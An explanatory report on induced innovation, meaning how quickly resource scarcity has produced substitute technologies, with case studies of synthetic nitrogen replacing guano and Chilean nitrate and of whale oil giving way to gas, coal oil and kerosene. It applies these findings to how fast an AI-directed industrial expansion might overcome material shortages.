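# How quickly resource scarcity has forced new technology, and what that implies for AI-directed industrial growth

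## What is induced innovation, and how can its speed be measured?

Induced innovation is invention aimed at using less of an input, or replacing it, because of its price or scarcity. An input is anything a producer has to buy or hire, such as labour, land, fuel or metal. Economic historians have long used the idea to explain why inventors in some times and places worked so hard at saving labour. Writers on natural resources use it to argue that the world will find a way round a shortage of oil or copper. The usual question is whether scarcity leads to new technology at all, but how long the technology takes often matters more in practice. A substitute that arrives forty years after a shortage began supports the theory but does little for people who needed the material in the meantime.

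### Hicks's hypothesis

The British economist John Hicks set out the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), while studying how economic progress changes the split of national income between labour and capital. He noticed that most of the obvious inventions saved labour. Clear cases of capital-saving inventions were hard to find, and wireless was the standard one. He considered two explanations and found both weak. One was that people notice labour-saving machines more because they cause more social friction. The other was that the physics and mechanics of the previous two centuries happened to favour heavy machinery, although wireless also came out of physics.

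His own answer was that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention", particularly invention that uses less of whichever input has become relatively expensive. Capital had grown faster than labour in Europe for several centuries, which made labour relatively more expensive, so inventors worked on ways to save labour.

Hicks called inventions that result from a price change "induced" and all others "autonomous". He divided induced inventions into two kinds. Some are profitable only because the price has changed. Others would have been profitable at the old prices too, but nobody knew of them until the price change made somebody look. He had wages in mind, but the distinction matters at least as much for materials. Once a shortage ends, producers have a reason to return to the old material if the substitute was profitable only while that material was expensive, but not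 if the substitute is more profitable even at the old price.

Hicks later called *The Theory of Wages* a "juvenile work" and let it go out of print. Some seventy years after the book appeared, Flatau judged in *Hicks's The Theory of Wages* that Hicks had been too hard on himself, and that the treatment of induced inventions was one of the parts of the book that mattered for later theory.

Other economists attacked the hypothesis itself. Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, quotes W. E. G. Salter's argument as typical. Salter argued that firms want to reduce total costs, whether by saving labour or capital, so higher wages give them no special reason to look for labour-saving methods. Rosenberg, an economic historian, found this disquieting because nineteenth-century inventors had repeatedly said they were trying to save a particular input.

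He did not dispute Salter's logic, but argued that because the incentive to cut costs is always there, it explains little about when a given invention appears. Something else has to direct a firm to a particular problem, and in England between about 1820 and 1860 it was often a strike. In 1825 a delegation of Manchester cotton manufacturers whose skilled spinners were on strike asked the engineer Richard Roberts for help, and he built them the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine. When William Fairbairn's boiler-makers went on strike, he developed a riveting machine, which he patented in 1837. By his account, it let two men and a boy fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day.

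Rosenberg admitted that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and an employer's own account of why he bought a machine is not neutral evidence. Still, his argument is useful when applied to raw materials. Salter's objection is strongest when an input becomes slightly more expensive and the firm can make up the loss elsewhere. It is much weaker when rubber stops arriving, because a firm can't make tyres without rubber, however much it saves on wages. William Fellner, another critic Rosenberg quotes, limited his version of the objection to markets where the input isn't rationed, and a blockade is an extreme form of rationing. The theory of directed technical change, which models how inventors choose which input to make more productive, later gave economists a more formal way to argue the point.

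### Kinds of scarcity and kinds of response

Rosenberg extended the question from labour to natural resources. In *Innovative responses to materials shortages*, first published in 1973 amid many apocalyptic books about the limits to growth, he called their extreme pessimism unwarranted. Jason Crawford goes further in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*, arguing that it is no coincidence when relief comes just in time. A shortage, or the prospect of one, raises prices, and high prices fund the search for new deposits, better methods and substitutes. Testing this claim about timing requires dating actual shortages.

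How much time people have to respond, though, depends on what causes the shortage. When a deposit runs down, they have decades of notice, because miners take the rich ore first and gradually move to poorer ground. Copper ore held 12% copper or more in the eighteenth century and less than 1% by the end of the twentieth, according to Crawford. Miners now dig out 16 times as much stone for each unit of copper as they did in 1900, but the price has stayed mostly flat because extraction has become about 16 times more efficient.

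A war, an embargo or a strike can also cut buyers off overnight from a mine or plantation that is still intact.

In other cases demand outgrows supply. When electrification made copper essential, the geologist Ira Joralemon warned in 1924 that the world's copper would last "hardly a score of years". Fast industrial growth brings this kind of scarcity even where ore is plentiful, because new mines may not open as quickly as new factories need metal.

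Warnings like Joralemon's often go wrong because they confuse reserves with resources. Reserves are the deposits worth mining at today's prices with today's methods. Resources also include deposits that are not yet worth mining, or that geologists only estimate to exist. A higher price or a better method turns resources into reserves, so dividing reserves by yearly use usually gives too early a date for exhaustion.

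Producers who face a shortage have five ways out:

- extract more, from poorer deposits or with better methods
- practise thrift, which means using less of the material for the same purpose
- recycle
- switch to a substitute that people already know how to make
- invent a new substitute

Only the last is invention in the strict sense. Hicks made much the same distinction for labour and capital, separating the search for new methods from the use of known methods that had not been profitable before. He suspected that a good part of this substitution was established machinery spreading to firms that previously could not afford it.

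The distinction between thrift and invention is less clear in practice. Tilton (1984), in *Material Substitution*, summarised three case studies of American industries that used tin, a metal whose price rose substantially in the 1970s. Between 1950 and 1977, the tin in an average tinplate drinks can fell by 93%. This counts as thrift, but it depended on new processes such as electrolytic plating, which applies the tin with an electric current. Wartime bottle-makers, by contrast, saved glass with practically no new process, by making the bottles thinner, though more of them broke. Where thrift or extra extraction needs a new process, it makes sense to treat that process as an invention with its own history.

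Tilton also found that a rise in a material's price has less effect on buyers further along the supply chain. Tin made up between 18% and 35% of the cost of certain stabilisers, the chemicals that keep PVC plastic from decomposing during heating, but 1% or less of the price of the finished pipe. The stabiliser makers cut the tin content by nearly half. Builders had no reason to care about the price of tin and kept replacing copper and iron pipe with plastic, which increased demand for tin. The incentive to innovate that Hicks described seems to work on people for whom the expensive input is a large share of costs.

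How fast firms respond depends on the technology and equipment they already have. Some can-making lines of the late 1970s could change from tinplate to aluminium in four hours. Where the technology existed but the equipment did not, firms took longer than the building work required, because they waited to be sure that the price would stay high. The delay was longest and least predictable where somebody had to develop the technology first, but this route did the most to reduce the use of tin. Tilton says that three case studies are a small base, but the range, from a four-hour changeover to a decade of research, is too wide for an average to be meaningful.

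### Four dates

Two historians can therefore look at one shortage and disagree about how quickly technology answered it, without either getting a fact wrong. They need to agree on which events they are timing. Four dates cover most cases:

- The scarcity signal is when a price rise, a blockade or a credible public warning showed that supply would fall short.
- The demonstration is when somebody first showed a working substitute at small scale.
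- The first plant is when a producer first made the substitute commercially.
- Displacement is when the substitute supplied half of the use in question.

They need not happen in that order. Chemists often demonstrate a substitute long before the original runs short. The head start is whatever relevant knowledge or equipment already exists at the scarcity signal. The can-making line that could switch metals in an afternoon had a nearly complete head start.

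All of the dates can be disputed, and the date of the signal is the hardest to settle because a credible warning can be wrong. The United States Geological Survey forecast in 1909 that American oil output would reach zero about 1935, and repeated the forecast for almost twenty years. Crawford notes that output reached a record 4.8 billion barrels in 2024. Measuring from 1909 would time the response to a shortage that never came. A price rise or a blockade, where there is one, is a safer starting point.

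Whether a material has been displaced depends on how one defines the "use in question". In the early 1950s glass bottles held nearly the whole American market for packaged beer and soft drinks. By 1977, according to Tilton's figures, they held 40% of the market for beer and 62% for soft drinks, so cans and other rivals had taken more than half of the beer market but well under half of the soft drink market. Half is also an arbitrary threshold, but a lower one would count substitutes that still left most users dependent on the old material.

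An invented example shows how much the measured speed depends on the choice of start and end dates. Suppose a country seals its water pipes with a resin that comes from a single foreign port. In 1880 a chemist makes an artificial resin in the laboratory, but it attracts little interest. In 1900 a war closes the port. A factory begins to sell the artificial resin in 1903, and by 1918 it seals half of the country's new pipes.

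| Interval | Years |
|---|---|
| Scarcity signal to first plant | 3 |
| Scarcity signal to displacement | 18 |
| Demonstration to first plant | 23 |
| Demonstration to displacement | 38 |

Someone who wants to praise wartime ingenuity will say the substitute took three years, someone who had pipes to seal during the war would say eighteen, and a historian of chemistry might say thirty-eight. All three figures fit the dates. The signal came twenty years after the demonstration, so the war induced a factory, and perhaps some clever engineering inside it, but not the artificial resin. A reader who hears only "three years" will mistake it for the time needed to invent a substitute from nothing.

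The four dates also don't establish cause, since they measure only how long a change took. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would exhaust its coal, and he saw no prospect of relief. But British coal never ran out. Producers found oil and gas, which eventually took over much of coal's work, and coal output fell as users switched. In Hicks's terms much of that change was probably autonomous, so it would be a mistake to date it from Jevons's warning and call it a very slow response to scarcity. Showing that scarcity caused a change requires separate evidence, such as what the inventors were trying to do and who paid them.

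### Why the question is asked about AI

Some researchers expect an AI-directed expansion, in which AI systems design, plan and run industrial production and robots do most of the physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, tentatively estimates that the stock of robots in such an economy would first double in about a year. Its basic growth calculation ignores resource constraints "for simplicity". It does predict that energy, rather than raw materials, would limit how many robots the Earth could eventually support, but this leaves largely open whether mines and refineries could keep pace on the way there. If industry doubled every year and an essential material ran short, a substitute that took fifteen years to arrive would come many doublings too late. Unless AI could shorten those fifteen years, the expansion would have to slow down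 or rely on extracting more, using less, recycling, and substitutes that people already know how to make.

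## How long did it take to replace guano and Chilean nitrate?

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Nearly four-fifths of the air is nitrogen, but its atoms are bound in pairs, and plants can use it only after something breaks the pairs and joins the nitrogen to hydrogen or oxygen. Chemists call the result fixed nitrogen. Lightning fixes a little, and certain bacteria fix much more. Nineteenth-century farmers who wanted more than their soil and manure provided had to buy it from the few places where it had built up over centuries. So did makers of explosives, who needed it for nitric acid.

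### From guano to nitrate

The coast of Peru was the most famous of these places. Seabirds there feed on enormous shoals of fish, and their droppings, or guano, kept their nitrogen because almost no rain fell to wash it out. Cushman (2005) estimates in *The Most Valuable Birds in the World* that Peru exported 12.7 million tons of guano between 1840 and 1880, for about £150 million. The price ranged from $25 to $50 a ton, according to the encyclopedia entry *Guano Industry*. Diggers had emptied the main deposits by 1879.

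Replacing guano required no new invention. Miners extracted sodium nitrate, or Chile saltpetre, from huge beds of a mineral called caliche further south, in the Atacama Desert. By 1879 the nitrate was valuable enough for Peru and Bolivia to fight Chile over it. Chile won and took Peru's nitrate fields. According to Olinger's *The Guano Age in Peru*, the guano boom ended when farmers came to prefer nitrate. In this report's terms, this was substitution with a complete head start, so it gives no evidence about how fast people invent.

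In 1909 Peru set up a company that revived the guano industry and was required to protect the birds. The company came to manage them rather like farm animals and left the islands undisturbed between harvests. Cushman puts its total output at 7.6 million tonnes by 1965, when an El Niño event, a periodic warming of the coastal waters, finished the industry. The guano went to Peruvian farms. Average yearly output was less than half that of the boom, so the birds could never have kept Europe supplied.

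### Was nitrate scarce in 1898?

The best-known warning that Chilean nitrate would not last came from the British chemist William Crookes, in his 1898 presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Chilean nitrate still supplied two-thirds of the world's fixed nitrogen fertiliser in 1914, according to *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort* (Travis, 2015).

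The third edition of *The Wheat Problem* (Crookes, 1917) reprints the address. Crookes calculated that wheat harvests would fall short by 1931, because the number of people who ate wheat was growing and the land suitable for new wheat fields was running out. He thought the remedy was fertiliser, since a moderate dressing would raise the world's average yield from 12.7 bushels an acre to 20. But Chile could not supply nitrate on that scale, so chemists would have to take nitrogen from the air.

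The claim that nitrate would run out therefore depended on a large rise in demand. According to *Bread Supplied from the Atmosphere*, an article about the American D. R. Lovejoy's attempt to make nitrates at Niagara Falls, the world used 1.25 million tons of nitrate a year and known deposits would last fifty years. The article put the extra nitrate needed to feed the world in thirty years' time at 12 million tons a year. If the fifty years assumed no growth in use, the same deposits would last less than five years at the higher rate.

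Many people thought Crookes was exaggerating. John Lawes and Henry Gilbert, who had spent decades on fertiliser experiments at Rothamsted in England, did not share his anxiety. Three days after the address, a writer in the London weekly The Spectator recalled the coal scare Jevons had started and guessed that this one too would prove "not so black" as Crookes had painted it. Crookes replied in 1899 that he had meant a warning, not a prophecy, but he invited his critics to stone him as a false prophet if another generation of wasteful farming proved him wrong.

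*Electric Arcs, Cyanamide, Carl Bosch and Fritz Haber* (Travis 2015) reports estimates that the nitrate reserves would last between two decades and half a century, while the nitrate industry claimed more than a century. The chemist Otto Witt said in 1905 that the deposits would begin to run out by the mid-1920s. In the same year Fritz Haber, a German chemist who later made the decisive experiment, cited an estimate that they would be exhausted by 1940. Most of these sources had an interest in the answer. Witt had advised investors in a Norwegian process for fixing nitrogen, and the nitrate companies had reason to reassure their customers.

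A better test of scarcity is whether cost was already driving buyers to alternatives, and it was not. Even in 1914 Chilean nitrate was the cheapest raw material for nitric acid. Scarcity in 1898 was therefore only a forecast, based on guesses about demand and the size of the deposits.

Europeans also worried that a war could cut off their nitrate supply. Chile held nearly all the nitrate, British investors had a share in the trade, and whoever controlled the sea could block the shipments. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading German chemist, wrote in 1903 that a power able to stop exports from Chile's few harbours could leave its enemy almost incapable of fighting. Travis lists the risk that the deposits would run out, the risk of war, and a wish to depend less on dyes among the reasons BASF, the largest German dye maker, started working on nitrogen.

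### Burning air and baking carbide

The obvious way to fix nitrogen was to imitate lightning. An electric arc heats air until its nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide. Reacting this with more oxygen and then water gives nitric acid, which limestone turns into calcium nitrate, a fertiliser. But nitric oxide breaks down again unless it cools very quickly, and very little of it forms. Gas leaving the Norwegian furnaces described below contained only 2–3% nitric oxide.

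Lovejoy and his partner Charles Bradley opened an arc factory at Niagara in 1902 and closed it within two years, because their furnaces were too complicated to work at full size. The arc process that succeeded owed much to luck. In February 1903 the Norwegian physicist Kristian Birkeland was demonstrating an electromagnetic cannon when it short-circuited, and he noticed that the magnetic field bent the flames at the muzzle. About a week later, at a dinner party, the engineer Samuel Eyde told him he wanted to fix nitrogen with the strongest artificial lightning possible. Birkeland thought of using a magnet to spread an arc into a wide disc of flame, which would touch more air. He and Eyde applied for a patent on 20 February.

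They started on a small factory at Notodden in Norway in May 1905, and by October 1907 it was in full-scale production. Norwegian output of calcium nitrate rose from 1,200 tons in 1906 to 71,000 tons in 1912. But the process used a great deal of electricity. BASF's own arc furnace consumed 14,800 kilowatt-hours per ton of nitric acid, or about 67,000 per ton of nitrogen. This was affordable only where power was very cheap, which usually meant near a waterfall.

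Calcium cyanamide also needed an electric furnace, and its inventors were not looking for a fertiliser at all. In 1895 the German chemists Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro were trying to find a new way to make cyanide, which mining companies use to extract gold. They found that calcium carbide, made from coke and lime, absorbs nitrogen when hot:

CaC₂ + N₂ → CaCN₂ + C

In 1898 a colleague, Fritz Rothe, helped to establish that the product was cyanamide. Three years later Frank's son Albert and another chemist, Hermann Freudenberg, found that it releases ammonia in the soil. Meanwhile the price of cyanide had collapsed because the Boer War slowed gold mining in South Africa, and their company needed something else to sell. A factory at Piano d'Orta in Italy began work in 1905 but failed because its externally heated retorts wore out. Frank solved this by putting a thin carbon electrode inside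 the carbide to start the reaction, which then gave out heat that helped to keep the carbide hot. The factory restarted with the new ovens in 1907, producing 4,000 tons a year, and by 1912 fourteen cyanamide factories were operating worldwide.

### Making ammonia from its elements

Ammonia synthesis eventually beat both of these processes. The reaction looks simple:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Chemists had known since the early nineteenth century that nitrogen and hydrogen could form ammonia, but finding an industrial method took more than a hundred years (Johnson 2022, *Making Ammonia*). The problem is that ammonia also breaks up into nitrogen and hydrogen, so the mixture settles at an equilibrium where the two reactions balance.

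The reaction gives out heat, so low temperatures favour ammonia, but nitrogen hardly reacts when cold. Heating speeds up both the formation and the break-up of ammonia. In 1904 Haber, working at Karlsruhe for a Viennese chemical company, passed the gases over hot iron at about 1,000 °C. He got only a trace of ammonia, 0.005% by the figure that later became famous, and gave up the work the following year.

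Pressure helps because four volumes of gas turn into two, so squeezing the mixture pushes it towards ammonia. The size of the effect follows from the equilibrium law. At a fixed temperature the quantity

p(NH₃)² ÷ [p(N₂) × p(H₂)³]

stays constant, where each p is the partial pressure, the part of the total pressure that one gas contributes. As long as there is little ammonia, p(N₂) is about a quarter of the total pressure and p(H₂) about three-quarters. The denominator therefore grows as the fourth power of the total pressure. For the ratio to stay constant, p(NH₃) has to grow as the square, which means that ammonia's share of the gas grows in direct proportion to the pressure. At 200 atmospheres Haber's 0.005% would become roughly 1%, and at a lower temperature it would be higher still. Haber calculated about 8% for 200 atmospheres and 600 °C.

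A catalyst speeds up the reaction without changing the equilibrium, so the reaction can run fast enough at a lower temperature, where the equilibrium is better.

Haber returned to ammonia because the physical chemist Walther Nernst disputed his results. In 1906 Nernst calculated from his new heat theorem that the yield Haber had reported was too high. Nernst did his own experiments under pressure, and Haber responded with experiments at about 30 atmospheres, which confirmed his earlier result. The chemist Gerhard Ertl, in his preface to Johnson's book, doubts that Haber would have succeeded without this dispute. The French chemist Henri Le Chatelier had already tried pressure and a catalyst in 1900, but abandoned the work when his apparatus blew up.

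In March 1908 BASF signed two research contracts with Haber, one for the electric arc, still his favoured method, and one for ammonia. His English assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, built a steel apparatus less than a metre high, with a valve of his own design that could control hot gas at high pressure. By March 1909 they had found that osmium, a rare metal then used in lamp filaments, was the best catalyst.

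Only about 5% of the gas turned into ammonia on each pass, so the apparatus cooled the gas until the ammonia liquefied, drained it off, and sent the rest through again with fresh nitrogen and hydrogen. The outgoing gas heated the incoming gas.

Three men from BASF came to see the apparatus demonstrated on 1 July 1909: Carl Bosch, its nitrogen specialist, the chemist Alwin Mittasch and a mechanic. A bolt gave way under the pressure. Bosch could not wait for the repair and went home, but Mittasch stayed, and the next day the apparatus ran for about five hours and produced roughly two cubic centimetres of liquid ammonia a minute.

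### Four years from bench to factory

Osmium was too scarce to supply a factory. The roughly 100 grams that BASF bought for its experiments was probably most of the world's supply. Mittasch had to find a cheap substitute that worked nearly as well, and chemists had no theory to guide the search. A colleague designed a small pressure reactor that took two grams of catalyst in a removable cartridge, and BASF built thirty of them. Mittasch's team ran more than 6,500 tests on 2,500 mixtures, the kind of search that AI might now shorten. The answer was iron with a promoter, a small amount of another substance that makes the iron more active. The team first examined this catalyst in 1910 but kept testing alternatives until 1922, by which time it had run about 20,000 experiments.

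Bosch, meanwhile, had to build a reactor that did not burst. The best available steel tubes failed at the temperature and pressure the process needed. Bosch, who had studied metallurgy before he became a chemist, examined the broken steel and found that hydrogen had caused the damage, not nitrogen as first suspected. Hot hydrogen under pressure diffused into the steel and combined with the small amount of carbon that gives it strength. This formed methane, which blistered the steel and left it brittle. A thicker wall would only have delayed the failure.

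In February 1911 he solved the problem by using two walls. The inner one was soft iron, with so little carbon that hydrogen could not harm it, and the outer one was ordinary steel, which bore the load. Hydrogen still leaked through the iron, but it lost its pressure on the way and escaped through small holes in the steel without damaging it. His engineers had encased the test reactors in concrete because they expected explosions.

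BASF also needed cheap, very pure gas and compressors larger than any that chemical firms had used at such pressures. It made hydrogen and nitrogen from coke, steam and air, and then had to remove the carbon monoxide, which poisons the catalyst. A rival dye company, Hoechst, challenged the ammonia patents and lost in March 1912. Assembly of the equipment began in September 1912 at Oppau, near BASF's main works, and the plant started production on 9 September 1913 at 20 tons of ammonia a day. BASF's *First Ammonia Synthesis Plant* dates the company's work on the project from 1908, so production began five years after that work started and fifty months after the July demonstration.

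A four-metre reactor passed its trial in March 1911, twenty months after the demonstration. Assembly began eighteen months later and took twelve months. Most of the wait came after the reactor had stopped bursting, though engineers were still working on gas supply and reactor design during that time.

### The blockade

In 1913 Germany used 222,500 tons of fixed nitrogen, according to a 1919 German newspaper report cited in Travis's lecture. Chilean nitrate supplied 116,000 tons (52%). Gasworks, which obtained ammonia as a by-product of heating coal, supplied 92,000 tons. Cyanamide, Norwegian nitrate and ammonia from Oppau together supplied 14,500 tons, less than 7%.

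The German army had planned for a short war. When the advance on Paris failed in September 1914, it needed 12,000 tons of explosives a month or more, a scale nobody had prepared for. Captured nitrate helped for a while, including over 20,000 tons that the Belgians had left at Antwerp. After reviewing the position for the War Ministry, the chemist Emil Fischer recommended on 1 October making ammonia on a large scale and turning it into nitric acid. Bosch had to explain to senior officers what nitrate was for. On 8 December the British navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, and from then until the end of the war the British blockade kept Chilean nitrate from reaching Germany directly.

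Ammonia must be oxidised to nitric acid before it can be used to make explosives. Ostwald developed a way to do this with a platinum catalyst in 1900–1901, and a colliery company had run a plant since 1908, but it made only 1,495 tons of acid in 1911. Platinum came from Russia, now an enemy, so Mittasch's discovery of an iron-bismuth catalyst mattered a great deal. In January 1915 BASF agreed to a massive expansion in return for a state subsidy of six million marks. It began producing concentrated nitric acid in May, five months after the blockade took full effect.

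For some years cyanamide contributed at least as much to the war effort as ammonia synthesis did. Hoechst produced 375 tons of nitric acid a day in 1918, compared with BASF's 140. Much of Hoechst's acid came from cyanamide, although by then it was also using some ammonia from Oppau. But ammonia synthesis grew fastest. BASF began building a second plant, at Leuna in central Germany, in May 1916, and the first tank wagons left it eleven months later. By the last stage of the war Oppau was making 250 tons a day and Leuna 400.

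Output had therefore risen more than thirtyfold in about five years, doubling roughly once a year. It started from a very small base and had state money and military priority. Over a full year, 650 tons a day would contain about 195,000 tons of nitrogen, almost nine-tenths of the nitrogen Germany used in 1913, not counting cyanamide. An estimate published soon after the war put Germany's peacetime potential at 500,000 tons of nitrogen fertilisers a year, 60% from ammonia synthesis and 20% each from gasworks and cyanamide.

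Travis suggests that without the war synthetic ammonia might have remained a promising novelty. This is possible for nitric acid, where Chilean nitrate was still cheaper, but it seems too pessimistic for fertiliser. By 1911 BASF was confident enough in Haber's method to give up its own arc furnaces, and it was selling ammonium sulphate from Oppau before the war. War spending certainly paid for Leuna, and the war probably brought the switch to synthetic ammonia forward by years, but BASF already had a commercial reason to expand.

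### Copying the process

Britain and the United States could read BASF's patents, but the patents did not disclose enough for anyone else to use the invention. Both countries also had less reason to hurry than Germany, because Chilean nitrate kept arriving even though German submarines were sinking merchant ships.

The electrical engineer Ernest Kilburn Scott told a London audience in 1912 that Britain did not fix a single ounce of nitrogen from the air. In November 1917 Lord Rhondda, Britain's food minister, wrote in his introduction to Crookes's book that the country had made only "some very small beginning". He called Britain and the United States laggards, and added that synthetic ammonia was theirs "in any quantity for the making". But the United States did not get its first commercial plant until 1921, and Britain did not get one until the end of 1924, eight and eleven years after Oppau.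 Both countries took longer to copy a process they knew worked than BASF had taken to develop it.

American companies had tried other methods. James Duke, a tobacco magnate, opened an arc plant in South Carolina in 1913 and closed it in 1916 because it used too much electricity. American Cyanamid had built a plant on the Canadian side of Niagara in eleven months in 1909, using a European licence and blueprints. The contrast with ammonia suggests that companies can copy a technology many years sooner when its owner is willing to sell it, though the cyanamide process was also easier to run.

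### Dating the replacement

Birkeland and Eyde's arc process took two or three years to get from a working demonstration to a plant that sold its product, from 1903 to 1905 or 1906. Cyanamide took six, from the soil tests of 1901 to the rebuilt Italian factory of 1907, and ammonia synthesis took four. Farmers could buy Norwegian synthetic nitrate about eight years after Crookes's warning, but only in tiny amounts.

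Displacement is harder to date. In Germany, synthetic nitrogen of all kinds passed half of the nitrogen supply during the First World War, by 1918 at the latest, though its share rose partly because Chilean nitrate had become unavailable. Worldwide, it overtook Chilean nitrate around the mid-1920s and supplied half of all fixed nitrogen by roughly the end of the decade. The table uses ammonia synthesis to date the demonstration and the first plant, but counts all synthetic nitrogen when dating displacement.

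| Event | Counting from Crookes's warning, 1898 | Counting from the blockade, December 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, July 1909 | 11 years | 5 years before |
| First plant, September 1913 | 15 years | 1 year before |
| Displacement in Germany, by 1918 | 20 years at most | 4 years at most |
| Displacement worldwide, about the end of the 1920s | about 30 years | about 15 years |

Germany already had most of the technology it needed to replace Chilean nitrate when war began in 1914, although the case is often cited as an example of wartime necessity producing an invention. It had a working ammonia plant, several cyanamide factories and a known way to make nitric acid from ammonia. It lacked capacity, which it could build in a few years with enough money and steel. BASF still had to improve the nitric acid step before it could deliver.

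The head start in 1898 was much smaller. Chemists knew the reactions, and electric furnaces were already in commercial use, but Nernst had not yet published the theorem that provoked Haber, and nobody had run a chemical plant at 200 atmospheres. Frank and Caro had begun work three years before Crookes spoke, and Lord Rayleigh, a British physicist, had suggested the arc one year before, so some of the invention was what Hicks called autonomous. The fear of shortage probably mattered most by giving BASF's management a reason to keep paying for nitrogen research through a decade of failed processes.

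## Did a shortage of whale oil bring about kerosene?

In the best-known story of scarcity forcing new technology, whalers killed so many whales that lamp oil ran short, its price rose, and the high price led inventors to kerosene. The joke that petroleum saved the whales is almost as old as the oil industry. In 1861, Vanity Fair printed a cartoon of whales celebrating the discovery of oil. *The whale oil myth surfaces again*, an essay on an environmental history website, dates the story's economic moral to the mid-1970s, when the banker Walter Wriston used it to argue for deregulating petroleum.

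Whalers sold two kinds of oil. Sperm oil, from the sperm whale, burned brightly, hardly smelled and stayed liquid in the cold. Ordinary whale oil, from baleen whales such as the right whale and the bowhead, smelled bad and cost less than half as much. Mills also lubricated their spindles with sperm oil, and railways lubricated their locomotives with whale oil.

### Did the whales run short?

*The Baleen Whales' Saving Grace* (McCollough and Check, 2010) collects estimates of how many whales Americans killed. From 1804 to 1900, American whalers took between 8% and 18% of the original stock of sperm whales, and less than 0.5% in their biggest year. They took a much larger share of baleen whales, killing nearly 180,000 from an original stock of at least 367,000. But they never took more than 7,000 in a year, and the stock could have replaced about 10,350 a year. The replacement figure applies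 the breeding rate of gray whales to every baleen species, and it hides local collapses, such as that of the bowheads off Greenland, which British and Dutch whalers wiped out.

Whales can become harder to catch long before they become rare. According to a Nantucket history on Whalesite, sperm whales were becoming scarce by the early 1840s, and four-year voyages often failed. The first Pacific whalers had needed only two or two and a half years (Tower, *A History of the American Whale Fishery*, 1907). The cost of fitting out a ship rose from about $10,000 in 1791 to between $30,000 and $60,000 by the mid-1800s, though the later ships were bigger. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Product Markets*, attribute the rising cost of oil mainly to the difficulty of finding crews as the industry grew.

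The table gives averages for each decade, calculated from the yearly figures of Davis and colleagues. Prices are for unrefined oil at New Bedford, the main whaling port, and are adjusted for inflation.

| Decade | Sperm oil, million gallons a year | Sperm oil, price per gallon | Whale oil, million gallons a year | Whale oil, price per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 4.3 | $1.08 | 7.5 | $0.41 |
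| 1850s | 2.7 | $1.41 | 6.9 | $0.62 |
| 1860s | 1.7 | $1.30 | 2.8 | $0.61 |
| 1870s | 1.3 | $1.11 | 1.3 | $0.49 |
| 1880s | 0.8 | $0.89 | 0.9 | $0.48 |
| 1890s | 0.4 | $0.76 | 0.3 | $0.50 |

Output fell and prices rose in the 1850s, as happens in a shortage, but from the 1870s both mostly fell, which suggests falling demand. So the second step of the popular story is true, at least for the 1850s, but a lack of whales explains only part of it.

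Demand explains much of the rest. New England's cotton spindles needed about 250,000 gallons of lubricant a year in the late 1820s and 1.4 million in the late 1850s. That was more than all the sperm oil then reaching the American market, so the mills must have been buying other oils too. Britain's whaling industry had collapsed, and exports, mostly to Britain, took nearly a third of American sperm oil in the 1850s. American buyers were left with 1.7 million gallons a year in the late 1850s, down from 4.6 million in the early 1840s.

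Popular accounts often exaggerate the price rise by confusing ordinary whale oil with sperm oil. The Petroleum History Institute's *Historic Prices* lists "whale oil" at 30½ cents a gallon in 1831 and 63 cents in 1843. In the price series of Davis and colleagues, the first figure is close to the price of ordinary whale oil, and the second is exactly the price of sperm oil. The historian Daniel Yergin wrote that consumers of the 1850s did not want to pay $2.50 a gallon. The average annual price of unrefined sperm oil never exceeded $1.77 in that decade, and it passed $2.50 only in 1866, when the Civil War had inflated all prices and kerosene was already on sale.

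### What people burned in the 1850s

Households that could not afford sperm oil could burn cheaper fuels. The American Oil & Gas Historical Society lists several, and Davis and colleagues give wholesale prices for some of them.

| Fuel | Source | Typical price | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm oil, refined | sperm whales | $1.63 a gallon | cost |
| Lard oil | pig fat | $0.90–0.94 a gallon | dearer than whale oil |
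| Whale oil, refined | baleen whales | $0.80 a gallon | smell, dim light |
| Camphene and burning fluid | turpentine, often with alcohol | about $0.50 a gallon | fires |
| Coal oil | coal | $0.50–0.75 a gallon | soot |
| Town gas, New York | coal | $0.40–0.70 per 100 cubic feet | available only near gas pipes |

Lard oil became a good lamp fuel in the late 1830s, when soap makers in Cincinnati found that heating lard with an alkali made it flow more easily. Camphene was redistilled turpentine, but people often used the same name for burning fluid, a mixture of about one part turpentine to four parts alcohol. Burning fluid gave a bright, pleasant-smelling light, but its vapour could catch fire when somebody refilled the lamp.

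Town gas began in Britain in the late eighteenth century, and Baltimore chartered the first American gas company in 1816. Gas spread slowly in the United States until 1846, when Congress cut the duty on the British coal best suited to making it from $1.75 to $0.40 a ton. In 1853 a gas plant opened in the whaling port of New Bedford, and members of prominent whaling families helped found and run it.

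Between 1850 and 1860, refined whale and fish oils fell from 67% to 21% of the value of the main lighting and lubricating products sold in the United States. By 1860, gas had 45%, coal oil 24%, and lard oil and similar animal oils about 9%. These figures, which Davis and colleagues took from the census, leave out candles and camphene. Even so, whalers had lost most of their market before petroleum arrived in quantity.

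### From coal oil to petroleum

Coal oil is the best candidate for an invention induced by scarcity, but its makers wanted it mainly to lubricate machines. The U.S. Chemical Manufacturing Company tried to extract a lubricant from coal because animal oils were scarce. In 1852 the pig supply and the whale catch both failed, and the industry's historian Arnold Daum thought this created the opportunity for the project. Davis and colleagues doubt that one bad year was decisive, but they find it entirely reasonable that inventors were concentrating on lubricants. The whalers' trade newspaper had already reported in January 1851 that the high price of oil had "forced many substitutes into the market".

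Abraham Gesner, a Canadian physician and geologist, patented his lamp fuel in 1854 and called it kerosene. A factory on Long Island soon began to make it. As a lamp fuel, coal oil was safer than camphene and cheaper than whale oil. It was a poor lubricant by itself, and engineers got the best results by mixing it with sperm or whale oil. In July 1861 the whalers' newspaper blamed coal oil, not petroleum, for the ruin of their trade.

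Edwin Drake struck oil at Titusville, Pennsylvania, on 27 August 1859. His backers already knew from a Yale professor that petroleum would yield kerosene, and refiners could adapt what they had learned from refining coal. The well therefore provided a much cheaper source of a product people were already buying. A whaling ship brought home at most 4,000 barrels after three or four years at sea, while one Pennsylvania well pumped 3,000 barrels in a day. The petroleum industry produced more oil in its second year than American whalers had in their best year.

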